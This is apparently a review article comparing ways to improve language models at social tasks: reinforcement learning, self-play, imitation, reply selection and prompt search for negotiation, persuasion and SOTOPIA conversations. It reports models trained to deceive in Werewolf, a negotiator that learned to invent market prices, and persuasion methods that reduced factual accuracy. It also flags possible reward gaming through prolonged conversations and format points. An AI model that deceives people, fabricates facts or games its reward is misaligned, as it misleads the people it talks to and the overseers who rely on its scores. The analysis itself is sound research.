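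Early in the conversation, the weights favour coherence, staying in character and building rapport. In the middle they favour progress and strategy, and near the end they balance closing the conversation with preserving the relationship. Suppose a friendly opening scores 0.5 on the two goal dimensions and on turn quality, and 1 on the other three. A hand-written schedule that the paper uses for comparison would give it a weighted average of 0.83 in the early stage and 0.68 in the late stage, so the same small talk scores lower near the end.

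The turn rewards can add up to more than the reward for the final outcome, even though the outcome has the larger multiplier. Ten turns can earn up to 3 points in total, while success earns 1 if the outcome score runs from 0 to 1. This could reward a model for prolonging a conversation. The turn-quality criteria penalise needless stalling, which should limit the problem, but *SocialRL* doesn't test whether they are enough.

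The value network turns these rewards into credit for each turn. The first step is to calculate how far a turn beat the prediction:

surprise = the turn's reward + 0.95 × predicted reward afterwards − predicted reward before.

If the network predicts 0.3 before an apology and 0.8 after it, and the apology earns a reward of 0.2, the surprise is 0.2 + (0.95 × 0.8) − 0.3 = 0.66. The apology gets credit immediately, even if the agreement it makes possible comes much later. Later surprises also count, but their weight falls by about 10% for each turn of delay. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes turns with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. Once a turn's probability has changed by 20%, PPO stops encouraging further change in that direction, to limit how much one batch of conversations can change the model.

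### A value estimate or a group average

GRPO needs no value network because it compares rewards with the average of a group. This works well when the replies in a group all answer the same message, as in *Sotopia-RL*. With groups of whole conversations, the average mixes very different situations. Here is an invented example in which the group's average is 0.6:

| Situation and reply | Expected reward | Actual reward | Credit against the expected reward | Credit against the group average |
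|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry partner, good apology | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Deal almost done, clumsy reply | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The group average penalises the good apology and rewards the clumsy reply. Over enough conversations these errors cancel out. Every reply to the angry partner gets 0.3 less than it should, so the better replies still come out ahead of the worse ones. The cost is noise, which means that training needs more conversations to find the right direction. *SocialRL* derives how much noise the group average adds:

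noise with group average ≈ noise with value estimate + the sum over turns of (expected reward − group average)²,

where each squared difference also depends on how strongly that turn affects the weights. In the example the extra term is 0.3² = 0.09 per turn. If rewards typically vary by 0.2 around their expected value, the ordinary noise is 0.2² = 0.04, so the group average more than triples it.

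Longer conversations have more turns at which the group average and the value network's estimate can differ, so the extra noise accumulates. The ordinary noise accumulates too, so the ratio of extra to ordinary noise doesn't necessarily get worse with length. The derivation also assumes a perfect value network. A real one makes errors, which add noise in the same way. If those errors are larger than the differences in the formula, the group average is the better choice.

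PPO, which uses a value network, worked better than GRPO in the experiments. With the same rewards and GPT-5.5 as the counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal in 52.5% of conversations before training, 53.4% after GRPO on whole conversations, and 63.3% after PPO. The paper reports repeating each test five times but doesn't report repeating the training, so some of the 9.9-point difference between PPO and GRPO could come from chance variation between training runs.

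### How much SocialRL gains, and from what

The main test uses 259 scenarios that SocialRL kept out of training. A judge counts a goal as achieved only if it can quote the counterpart agreeing to it. The judge also rates the change in the relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over four counterpart models, but the separate results for each counterpart matter for assessing transfer. Every row except GPT-5.5 uses Qwen2.5-7B.

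| Method | Goal achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 0.311 |
| SDPO | 43.9% | 0.310 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 47.4% | 0.292 |
| *Sotopia-RL* | 48.6% | 0.260 |
| *SocialRL* | 52.3% | 0.358 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 69.0% | 0.388 |

SocialRL raised the success rate by 10 points, a little over a third of the gap to GPT-5.5. Training the model only to imitate about 1,000 of GPT-4o's conversations achieved half of that gain but somewhat harmed relationships. The paper's team reimplemented SDPO and *Sotopia-RL* on the same data, so their rows may not show those methods at their best. Among the other models, the gain ranged from 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B to 21.8 for Gemma-3-4B, which started at only 30.5%.

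To see which rewards mattered, the paper retrained Qwen2.5-7B without each of the six dimensions and tested it with GPT-5.5.

| Dimension removed | What it rates | Goal achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Goal advancement | Progress towards the model's own goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Strategic positioning | Choosing when to hold firm, give way, ask or make an offer | 56.1% | 0.479 |
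| Relational attunement | Tact and attention to the counterpart's feelings | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Persona consistency | Staying in character | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Contextual coherence | Relevance, without contradiction or repetition | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Turn quality | Concise, natural messages that neither stall nor close too soon | 63.1% | 0.481 |

The two goal dimensions account for most of the success rate, and tact has the largest effect on the relationship. Removing all the turn rewards left only a single reward at the end, with a value network to pass it back to earlier turns. The model then scored 53.2%, barely above its untrained score.

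The evidence for changing the weights by stage is weaker. The best constant weights gave 60.9% and the hand-written schedule gave 60.4%, so shifting the weights by a fixed amount at each stage did not improve results on goals. Letting the reward model set the weights turn by turn gave 63.3%. The benefit seems to come more from adapting to the particular conversation than from the three stages.

In one published example, Ethan wants to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. Untrained Qwen, playing Ethan, replies "Sure, take your time," and Benjamin then sets himself a one-minute limit. The judge marks the goal as failed because Ethan didn't propose anything. In the trained version, Benjamin suggests using a timer if he stalls again, Ethan takes up the idea, and they agree on ninety seconds. The judge marks this as a success. The game speeds up in both versions, and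 in both the idea comes from Benjamin. The trained model turns his suggestion into an agreement, but this is weak evidence of long-term planning.

SocialRL's judge may also overrate the trained model, as SOTOPIA-π's did. The paper lists only one judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which apparently supplied both the outcome reward in training and the final scores. Its outcome scores for 100 conversations had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings of goal achievement, which suggests that it ranks conversations much as people do. But the correlation would be the same if the judge overrated every conversation by the same amount, and the paper doesn't compare human ratings of the model before and after training.

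### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents OMAR, a self-play method in which a single model plays every participant in a conversation, each with its own role and goal. The participants all write a message at the same time, then see what the others wrote. At the end of a SOTOPIA conversation, GPT-5 scores each participant, and the model learns from all the roles at once.

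OMAR assigns credit in two steps because passing a final reward back through every token of a long conversation gives very noisy estimates. It first treats each turn as one step and calculates that turn's credit. It then uses this credit as the reward at the end of the turn and distributes it over the turn's tokens. Jiang and colleagues chose PPO because the participants in a conversation affect each other's results, so comparing them with their group's average wouldn't make sense.

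Self-play makes progress hard to measure because if a model improves at both buying and selling, the gains can cancel out and leave its average score unchanged. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the trained Qwen2.5-7B talk to the untrained version in 100 conversations. The trained model did moderately better on the SOTOPIA scores it had trained on, and gained more on qualities that weren't part of the reward, especially seeking compromise. This may be partly because the judge gives partial credit for partly achieved goals, so a compromise can score higher than a stand-off. These gains are less certain because a GPT-5 model did the scoring in both training and testing.

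In the game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to find them and vote them out. The rules decide who wins, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Training rewarded the winning side, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained Qwen3-4B. Winning as a werewolf requires deceiving the other players, so this reward also trains deception. Werewolves who survived had hidden their identity more often than those who were voted out (59% against 35%). This links concealment to winning, but it doesn't show that training increased concealment, because it doesn't compare the model before and after training.

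A reward based on the final result also credits the winning side's bad messages, and in Werewolf one side always wins. The models learned to repeat the game's instructions or mix languages. To address this, Jiang and colleagues first trained the models by imitation, including on games played by human experts. During self-play, they had GPT-5 check every message, removed the reward from turns that failed, and stopped training early if quality fell. Training easily broke down without these measures, so the method needs more outside guidance than the term "self-play" suggests.

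### Firmer concessions

Two negotiation studies show in more detail what each stage of training changes. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, also call their method SocialRL, but it has little in common with the one above. They use PPO to train Qwen3-4B on six negotiation and scheduling tasks, with a single reward at the end that a program calculates from the agreement. Training on each task separately raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 also scored 0.619, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.708.

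The clearest change was in haggling over second-hand goods. Hua and colleagues report each offer relative to the asking price and the buyer's target price. The table converts their averages into dollars for an item with an asking price of $275 and a target of $209.

| Buyer | 1st offer | 2nd offer | 3rd offer | 4th offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
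| After reinforcement learning as well | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The untrained buyer opens at its target price, so its later offers can only go higher. Imitation taught it to open much lower, and reinforcement learning made it concede less on its second and third offers. In one negotiation, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190.

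Reinforcement learning alone failed on this task because the untrained model opened below its target in only 3% of games, which left almost no examples of that behaviour to reinforce. Imitation learning taught the model to open below its target and cut the share of messages in which the buyer revealed its target from 52.7% to 1.0%, but the model also learned to invent market prices.

On other tasks, imitation made the model more likely to concede. In a game about dividing camping supplies, the share of games in which it gave away too much rose from 17.3% to 29.4% after imitation, and was 13.6% after reinforcement learning. A model that imitates agreeable conversations learns to agree, but it learns what it loses by agreeing only when it is trained on a reward.

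In a calendar task, training made the model firmer, but it reached fewer agreements. The share of negotiations that ended with a meeting fell from 92% to 74%, while the share that secured the best available slot rose from 16% to 38%. (The model used for the "before" results had already been trained on another task.) The worst slot and no meeting both score zero. Subtracting the failed negotiations from the zero scores gives the share in which the model accepted the worst slot, which fell from about 55% to about 9%.

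Hua and colleagues also tested what to include in the examples the model imitates. On four of the tasks, imitating GPT-5.2's actions raised the average result from 0.454 to 0.500. Adding GPT-5.2's guesses about what the counterpart wanted and how it would react raised it to 0.546. Versions of the model that better predicted the counterpart's next move tended to negotiate better, while accuracy about the counterpart's preferences made little difference. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that knowing the other side's priorities is not enough to get a better contract.

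### Holding out or closing the deal

The same two stages had opposite effects in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion weights, to imitate DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself over the price of an item. They then trained the models with GRPO against GPT-4.1. In half the tests, no price could benefit both sides, so the right result was no deal. The table gives three of the clearest changes when the models bargained with GPT-4.1.

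| Model and measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deals reached when a good price existed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B buyer: share of the available gain when it made a deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B seller: deals made when no good price existed | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The models learned to hold out for better terms through imitation, then to close deals through reinforcement learning. After both stages, most results were within two percentage points of the untrained model's. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The model is rewarded for its share of the gain from a deal, but it scores zero on that part of the reward whether it walks away from a bad deal or accepts a loss, so it gains nothing by refusing.

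The average gain per negotiation is the share of deals reached multiplied by the gain per deal. Before training, the 14B seller gained an average of about 38% of what was available (0.973 × 39.4%). After imitation, it gained at most 34%, because better prices didn't make up for the lost deals. Moving back towards closing deals therefore made sense, and reinforcement learning brought the average to about 40%.

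The 8B buyer's results are different because an incentive to close deals can't fully explain them. Imitation raised both its deal rate, from 53.5% to 69.8%, and its gain per deal, so its average gain rose from 12% to 28%. After reinforcement learning, its average gain could not have been above 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the part of the reward that measures bargaining success. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the reward came from correctly formatted actions and consistent offers, so the model may have learned to secure those points even when doing so reduced its bargaining gains. Alternatively, the training may have worked badly.

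Hua and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt that the zero reward is the whole problem. Their price-bargaining tasks also gave zero reward both for no deal and for a deal at a loss, yet reinforcement learning made their buyers firmer. They used a value network and gave no points for format, but their models, tasks and counterparts were also different, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for accepting a loss, but they haven't tested it.

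## Studies that tried both approaches on the same task

Most of the results so far measure how much a method improves the model it starts from. They don't show which approach works better, because the experiments used different models, counterparts and judges. A few studies have tried a frozen-model method and fine-tuning on the same task. The strongest measured changes of opinion in real people and found that choosing among a model's replies worked much better than training the model to imitate persuasive conversations. The other comparisons are smaller or don't involve social tasks, and some give one approach an advantage.

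### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison needs both methods to start from the same base model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained negotiator with 30 billion weights earned more than twice the reward of leading frozen models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. This is a good result for training, but it doesn't show how much the same 30B model could have improved with better prompts or a search instead. *PRISMA* (2026) has a similar problem, because it compares fine-tuned Llama models with a prompted GPT-5-mini.

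Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) show in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* why the comparison should include the untrained model. They used reinforcement learning to train models from Google's Gemma 4 family as sellers, then tested the trained models, the untrained ones and two frozen frontier models on the same 1,152 negotiations. A seller scores between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and −0.3 for no deal.

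| Seller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, trained | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4 12B, untrained | 0.525 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.504 |

The trained model beat Claude by 0.086, but the untrained model was already 0.010 ahead, so training added 0.076. The experiment doesn't test whether a better prompt could have added as much.

Testing every seller on the same scenarios also makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard scenario lowers all their scores. If two sellers' scores correlate at 0.75 across scenarios, comparing them on the same scenarios halves the standard error of the difference. Getting the same precision from separate scenarios would take four times as many negotiations.

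Both methods should also be tested with the same partners, because a model's score can depend heavily on its partner. Ideally, neither method should have learned from the final judge.

Feedback during the test is easy to overlook. If a judge scores every turn for only one of the methods, that method has extra information as well as a different way of using it. The comparison may still be useful to someone who will have such a judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the weights frozen.

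The last condition is the total budget, which includes the data, the computing and the effort spent tuning each method. Tabacof and Joglekar first trained every size of model with the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The 4.5B model gained 0.023 at that rate, but 0.089 in about half as many steps when the rate was tripled. Anyone who tried only the first rate would have concluded that training barely helps a model of this size.

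### Imitation against reply selection, tested on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) comes closest to meeting these conditions. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with an opinion. A model's persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people it tried to persuade, minus the average for a control group that had no such conversation. Participants rated their own opinions, so the study didn't use a language-model judge to measure the outcome.

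The second experiment combined two methods in a two-by-two design:

| | Model sends its first reply | Model sends the best of at least 12 replies |
|---|---|---|
| **No persuasion training** | Base | Selection |
| **Imitates persuasive conversations** | Imitation | Both |

For imitation, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For selection, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move it furthest. They applied all four versions to Llama-3.1-8B and to Llama-3.1-405B, which has about 50 times as many weights.

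The difference between "selection" and "base" and the difference between "both" and "imitation" each estimate the effect of selection. Averaging the two estimates uses all the conversations. If they differed a lot, selection would have worked better with one kind of model than with the other.

Selection added 2.32 points to a base effect of 7.3, an improvement of almost a third. Imitation added 0.26, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The 95% range for imitation's effect, estimated from that p-value, is roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so it may have helped a little, but much less than selection. Neither method appeared to change the effect of the other. With selection, the 8B model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

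This is strong evidence that selection beat imitation, but selection had more resources. Its scorer learned from six times as many conversations and was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a far more capable model than Llama-3.1-8B. Selection also required at least 12 drafts for each reply.

The imitation data may also have been a poor guide. A conversation can end with a large change of opinion because the arguments were good or because the person was easy to persuade, and imitation gives both cases equal weight. The scorer could draw on comparisons between many successful and unsuccessful conversations, so it had a better chance of distinguishing good arguments from easily persuaded people.

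Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning. Training Llama's weights with the scorer's predictions as a reward might have made the better replies more common without the need for 12 drafts. The results therefore favour selection over imitation, but they do not show that frozen models do better than fine-tuned ones in general.

They also found that training can have a large effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than selection made. They treat the two versions as models of the same size that OpenAI trained differently. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so nobody outside the company can repeat the improvement or say what it cost.

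### Smaller gains on frontier models

Selection helped the leading commercial models much less. It changed their persuasive effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 points in the third, a weighted average of +0.63 points on a base effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so selecting among them makes less difference.

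A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A perfect scorer choosing the best of 12 replies would gain about 1.63σ on average, so a model whose replies vary half as much would gain half as much. Using 20 drafts, as the third experiment did, raises the gain only to about 1.87σ, so the extra drafts are unlikely to explain the improvement from −0.08 to 0.80. The models also changed between the experiments, with GPT-3.5 dropped and Grok-3 and the newer GPT-4o added.

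The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of these models, so there is no matching result for imitation. People using closed models often can't fine-tune them either, but they can still use selection.

### A better prompt did about as well

Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned one of eight strategies at random to each conversation, along with a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best strategy, giving people a lot of facts and evidence, was 2.29 points more persuasive than the basic prompt (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next best added 1.37 points. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

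The gains from the best prompt and from selection aren't directly comparable, even though they are almost identical. The prompt figure is an average over all three experiments, while the selection figure comes from two Llama models in one of them. The scorer also chose only among replies written under the same prompt, so its gain came on top of whatever the prompt contributed. Letting it choose among replies written under different prompts might have worked better.

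In another test, the researchers gave the models details about the person through the prompt, through fine-tuning or through the scorer. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. The choice between prompting and training made little difference here because the details weren't much help.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to check the models' factual claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

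| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation, Llama models | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | +2.29 points (all models) | From 78% to 62% (March 2025 GPT-4o) |

The prompt that asked for facts reduced accuracy the most. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of facts it knows well. Even a prompt that anyone can read and approve may make a model less truthful, as changing its weights can.

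The number of claims seems to explain persuasion better than their inaccuracy does. Across the prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive.

The added claims explain the prompt's effect better than they explain the effect of selection. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. Either the scorer selected for something else that persuades people, or the relation between claims and persuasion differs in the replies it chose.

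### Bargaining with feedback or with training

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The model played the buyer in nine simulated markets, some with one product and some with several. The seller was always DeepSeek-V3.2.

They score the buyer with a formula called MERIT:

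1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × bargaining power + 1.10 × match.

Surplus is the difference between the most the buyer was willing to pay and the price it paid, as a share of the gap between that maximum and the seller's cost. Bargaining power is how far the price fell from the seller's first offer, as a share of the gap between that offer and the cost. Match measures how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted. If a seller with a cost of $400 opens at $550, and a buyer willing to pay $500 gets exactly the product it wanted for $450, the score is (1.01 × 0.5) + (0.88 × 0.67) + (1.10 × 1), or about 2.2. Oh and colleagues set the weights to fit people's choices between pairs of negotiations.

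The prompting method gives the model this formula as guidance. The model estimates the seller's cost from its offers and works out how good a possible deal would be. The fine-tuned version is trained with LoRA to imitate negotiations that people preferred. The baseline, ReAct, prompts the model to reason before it acts.

| Method | One product: score | One product: deals | Several products: score | Several products: deals |
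|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| Formula in the prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

With one product, prompting helped slightly and fine-tuning hardly helped at all. With several products, both helped a lot, and fine-tuning was 0.049 ahead of prompting. Oh and colleagues conclude that training is better for managing several products, but they report no margins of error for this comparison. In their tests of other models, the standard deviation within a single market was usually between 0.1 and 0.2, so a gap of 0.049 is weak evidence that training is better.

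A failed negotiation probably scores zero, since methods that rarely reached a deal have very low scores. If so, dividing each score by the deal rate gives the average score among completed deals. With several products, this average is 1.51 for ReAct, 1.63 for the formula and 1.57 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model thus seems to have made somewhat worse deals than the model prompted with the formula, but reached more of them.

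The two versions also received different information. The prompted model was given the scoring formula, while the fine-tuned model was trained only on examples, all from markets with several products and sellers who might mislead the buyer. This could explain why training helped mainly when there were several products, even against a seller that wasn't in the training data. A cleaner test would also put the formula in the fine-tuned model's prompt. If the two gains added up, the methods could be used together.

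The choice of base model mattered more than the choice between methods. With the ordinary ReAct prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 1.849 with one product and 1.950 with several, well above either improved version of gpt-oss-20b. Bergemann and colleagues argue that the base model's strategic reasoning limits what prompting can achieve. The final scores here fit that view, since stronger models generally scored higher. But a weak model can still gain a lot. With several products, gpt-oss-20b gained the most from the formula of the six models that bargained with DeepSeek-V3.2.

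### ALSO against two trained models

Li and colleagues compared ALSO, which selects a strategy instruction at every turn, with AMPO and DSI, two methods that train the model's weights. AMPO teaches a model how much to reason before each reply. DSI, from the *Sotopia-Ω* paper, trains a model on conversations generated using strategy instructions. All three used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that talked to a copy of itself on part of SOTOPIA.

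| Method | Weights of the language model | Goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALSO | Frozen | 7.26 | 3.58 |
| AMPO | Trained | 7.85 | 3.54 |
| DSI | Trained | 7.31 | 3.51 |

ALSO had the highest Overall score but the lowest goal score. Overall is the average of seven scores, so ALSO's lead of 0.04 over AMPO amounts to 0.28 points in total. ALSO was 0.59 behind AMPO on goals, so it must have been about 0.87 ahead on the other six scores combined, which the paper doesn't break down. Someone who needs an agent to achieve its goal would prefer AMPO on these results.

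The differences may also be noise. Li and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison and don't state how many conversations it used. Even with the full set of 450 tasks, the standard errors in their main experiment imply an uncertainty of about 0.03 for a difference in Overall, so a lead of 0.04 would be weak evidence. AMPO's lead on goals would be convincing with that many tasks, but with only 14 conversations, as in their tests of ALSO's parts, its standard error would be about 0.6, as large as the lead.

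A judge also scored every turn of ALSO's test conversations, giving it feedback that the trained models, AMPO and DSI, did not get during testing. They had learned from about 2,000 conversations beforehand. If the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, as in the main experiments, the small Qwen model was getting guidance from a much larger one. Li and colleagues reasonably present ALSO's lack of training data as an advantage, but the judge's scores also supplied data.

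The table has no row for untrained Qwen, so it is unclear how much any of the three methods improved the model. This omission matters because in the AMPO study, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B talking to itself had a goal score of 7.91 across all the SOTOPIA scenarios, although that isn't directly comparable with a score on part of the benchmark. The results suggest that ALSO can reach roughly the same Overall score as trained models when a judge is available. A better test would run ALSO on the AMPO-trained model, or use the same judge to choose among several replies from the AMPO-trained model.

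### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

The best-known claim that prompts can beat training comes from a study of tasks other than social interaction. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt search with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, starting both from Qwen3-8B.

Unlike OPRO, GEPA learns from transcripts and written explanations as well as scores. It goes through these steps:

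1. It tries one of its prompts on a few training examples.
2. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any explanation of what went wrong, then rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.
4. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA looks for prompts that have the best score on at least one example, and favours those that lead on many.

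The last step keeps a prompt that solves unusual cases even if its average score is mediocre, so its useful parts can appear in later prompts.

| Task | What it tests | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answering questions from several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against several documents | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without revealing private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
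| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| **Average** | | **45.23** | **48.91** | **54.85** |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about 6 percentage points, but more than 90% of it comes from the two tasks that involve finding several documents. On the other four tasks, the average lead is 0.65 points, and GRPO does clearly better on competition mathematics.

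The two document tasks suit prompt search particularly well because a model can follow written advice about searching immediately, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to learn the same habit from scores alone. In one example, GEPA turned a one-line instruction for writing a search query into detailed advice to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

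Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer trials than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 trials and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's complete searches averaged 3,936 trials, about a sixth of the number GRPO used. GRPO trained LoRA adapters, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result, so the adapters don't seem to explain why GRPO did worse.

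GEPA received written explanations of why an attempt had failed, while GRPO received only a numerical score. Using such explanations is an advantage of learning through language, but the experiment therefore varied the feedback as well as whether the method changed the prompt or the weights. A training method that also learned from written explanations might do better than GRPO.

Another practical benefit of GEPA is that its prompts can be used with a different model. Prompts it developed with Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.03 to 62.03. LoRA adapters trained for Qwen can't be transferred in this way.

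GEPA's advantage looks narrower in a later test. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, on five non-social benchmarks. GEPA had the higher average with both models tested, by 43.02 to 39.99 with Qwen3.5-9B and by 21.29 to 21.01 with Llama-3.1-8B. But it beat the original prompt in only five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and DPO did so in three.

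| Model and benchmarks | Original prompt | DPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 40.7 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen, average of the other four | 41.6 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 32.3 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama, average of the other four | 16.2 | 16.0 | 16.4 |

Almost all of GEPA's benefit was again on HotpotQA, where DPO matched it with Llama. On the other benchmarks, neither method made much difference on average. Zhou and Cheng's own prompt search did better, with gains in all ten cases, so GEPA's weak results don't mean that prompt search had reached its limit.

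DPO probably wasn't at its best either. Zhou and Cheng trained it on only 150 questions per benchmark, with four sampled answers to each, and always used the model from the end of training. The prompt searches, by contrast, could compare candidates on up to 300 further examples and keep the best. Zhou and Cheng state that they compared final performance without equalizing the resources each method used.

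The largest gains in both studies came from a task in which an evaluator can explain a failure precisely, for example by naming the document that a search missed. An evaluator can rarely do this for a negotiation. After a failed deal, a judge may write that the seller should have conceded earlier, but it can't determine whether the buyer would have accepted. If the judge is wrong, a prompt search that learns from its explanations will write the mistake into the prompt. GEPA's lead over reinforcement learning therefore justifies including a good prompt search in social experiments, though the result may not be the same.

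## Counting the cost

Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes up front, while most of the cost of strategy selection and simulation comes with each conversation. Which approach is cheaper therefore depends largely on how many conversations there will be.

| Item | Frozen model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Practice conversations | None for a hand-written prompt, thousands for a trained scorer or a thorough search | Usually thousands |
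| Training compute | None, or a small network | The model or its adapters, often over several trial runs |
| Judge calls | During the search, or in every conversation | During data collection and training |
| Extra calls in use | From one small call per reply to dozens of large ones | Usually none |
| Delay | Can be long | Little or none |
| Upkeep | Retesting prompts and judges | Retesting, and sometimes retraining |
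| New base model | Retest, and perhaps search again | Train again |

Steering a frozen model can still require many practice conversations up front. OPRO's default search produces 1,600 instructions, so testing each in ten conversations would take 16,000 conversations. A search as sample-efficient as GEPA's would need far fewer.

### Calls during a conversation

For an episode of 20 turns, Li and colleagues give the call counts below.

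| Method | Writing messages | Judging | Writing new prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| ALSO or INSTINCT | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| OPRO | 40 | 20 | 4 | 64 |
| EvoPrompt | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

These counts are for episodes in which both characters write a message on every turn. Only one character speaks on an ordinary SOTOPIA turn, so an episode of 20 messages would need about half as many writing calls.

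ALSO appears to need no more calls than using no strategy, but only because the count includes a judge for both, and a plain agent in real use doesn't need one. Someone who runs one side of the conversation would make 20 calls without ALSO and 40 with it. The method also runs an embedding model with eight billion weights and retrains its small network after every turn. Li and colleagues used a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, although the language models ran on an outside service.

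### Calls during a simulation

Simulation needs many more calls. In the negotiation games of Liu and colleagues, an episode lasts up to ten turns. An agent that moves second speaks on turns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which leaves 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 turns to simulate after each of its candidates. With five candidates at each point, the number of simulated messages is

5 × (8 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 0) = 100.

The agent also writes 25 candidates, so it produces up to 125 messages to send five. With N candidates per message and an even limit of H turns, it simulates N × H × (H − 2) / 4 messages. Doubling the limit to 20 turns raises the number of simulated messages from 100 to 450, while the number sent only doubles.

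Liu and colleagues report token use as a power of two. The table converts their figures for Gemini and adds the largest increase we would expect from the message count.

| Candidates | Tokens | Multiple of the plain agent | Multiple predicted if no game ends early | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 24,500 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 149,000 | 6 | 10 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 278,000 | 11 | 20 | 12.13 |
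| 6 | 543,000 | 22 | 30 | 12.93 |
| 8 | 627,000 | 26 | 40 | 11.60 |
| 10 | 707,000 | 29 | 50 | 12.73 |

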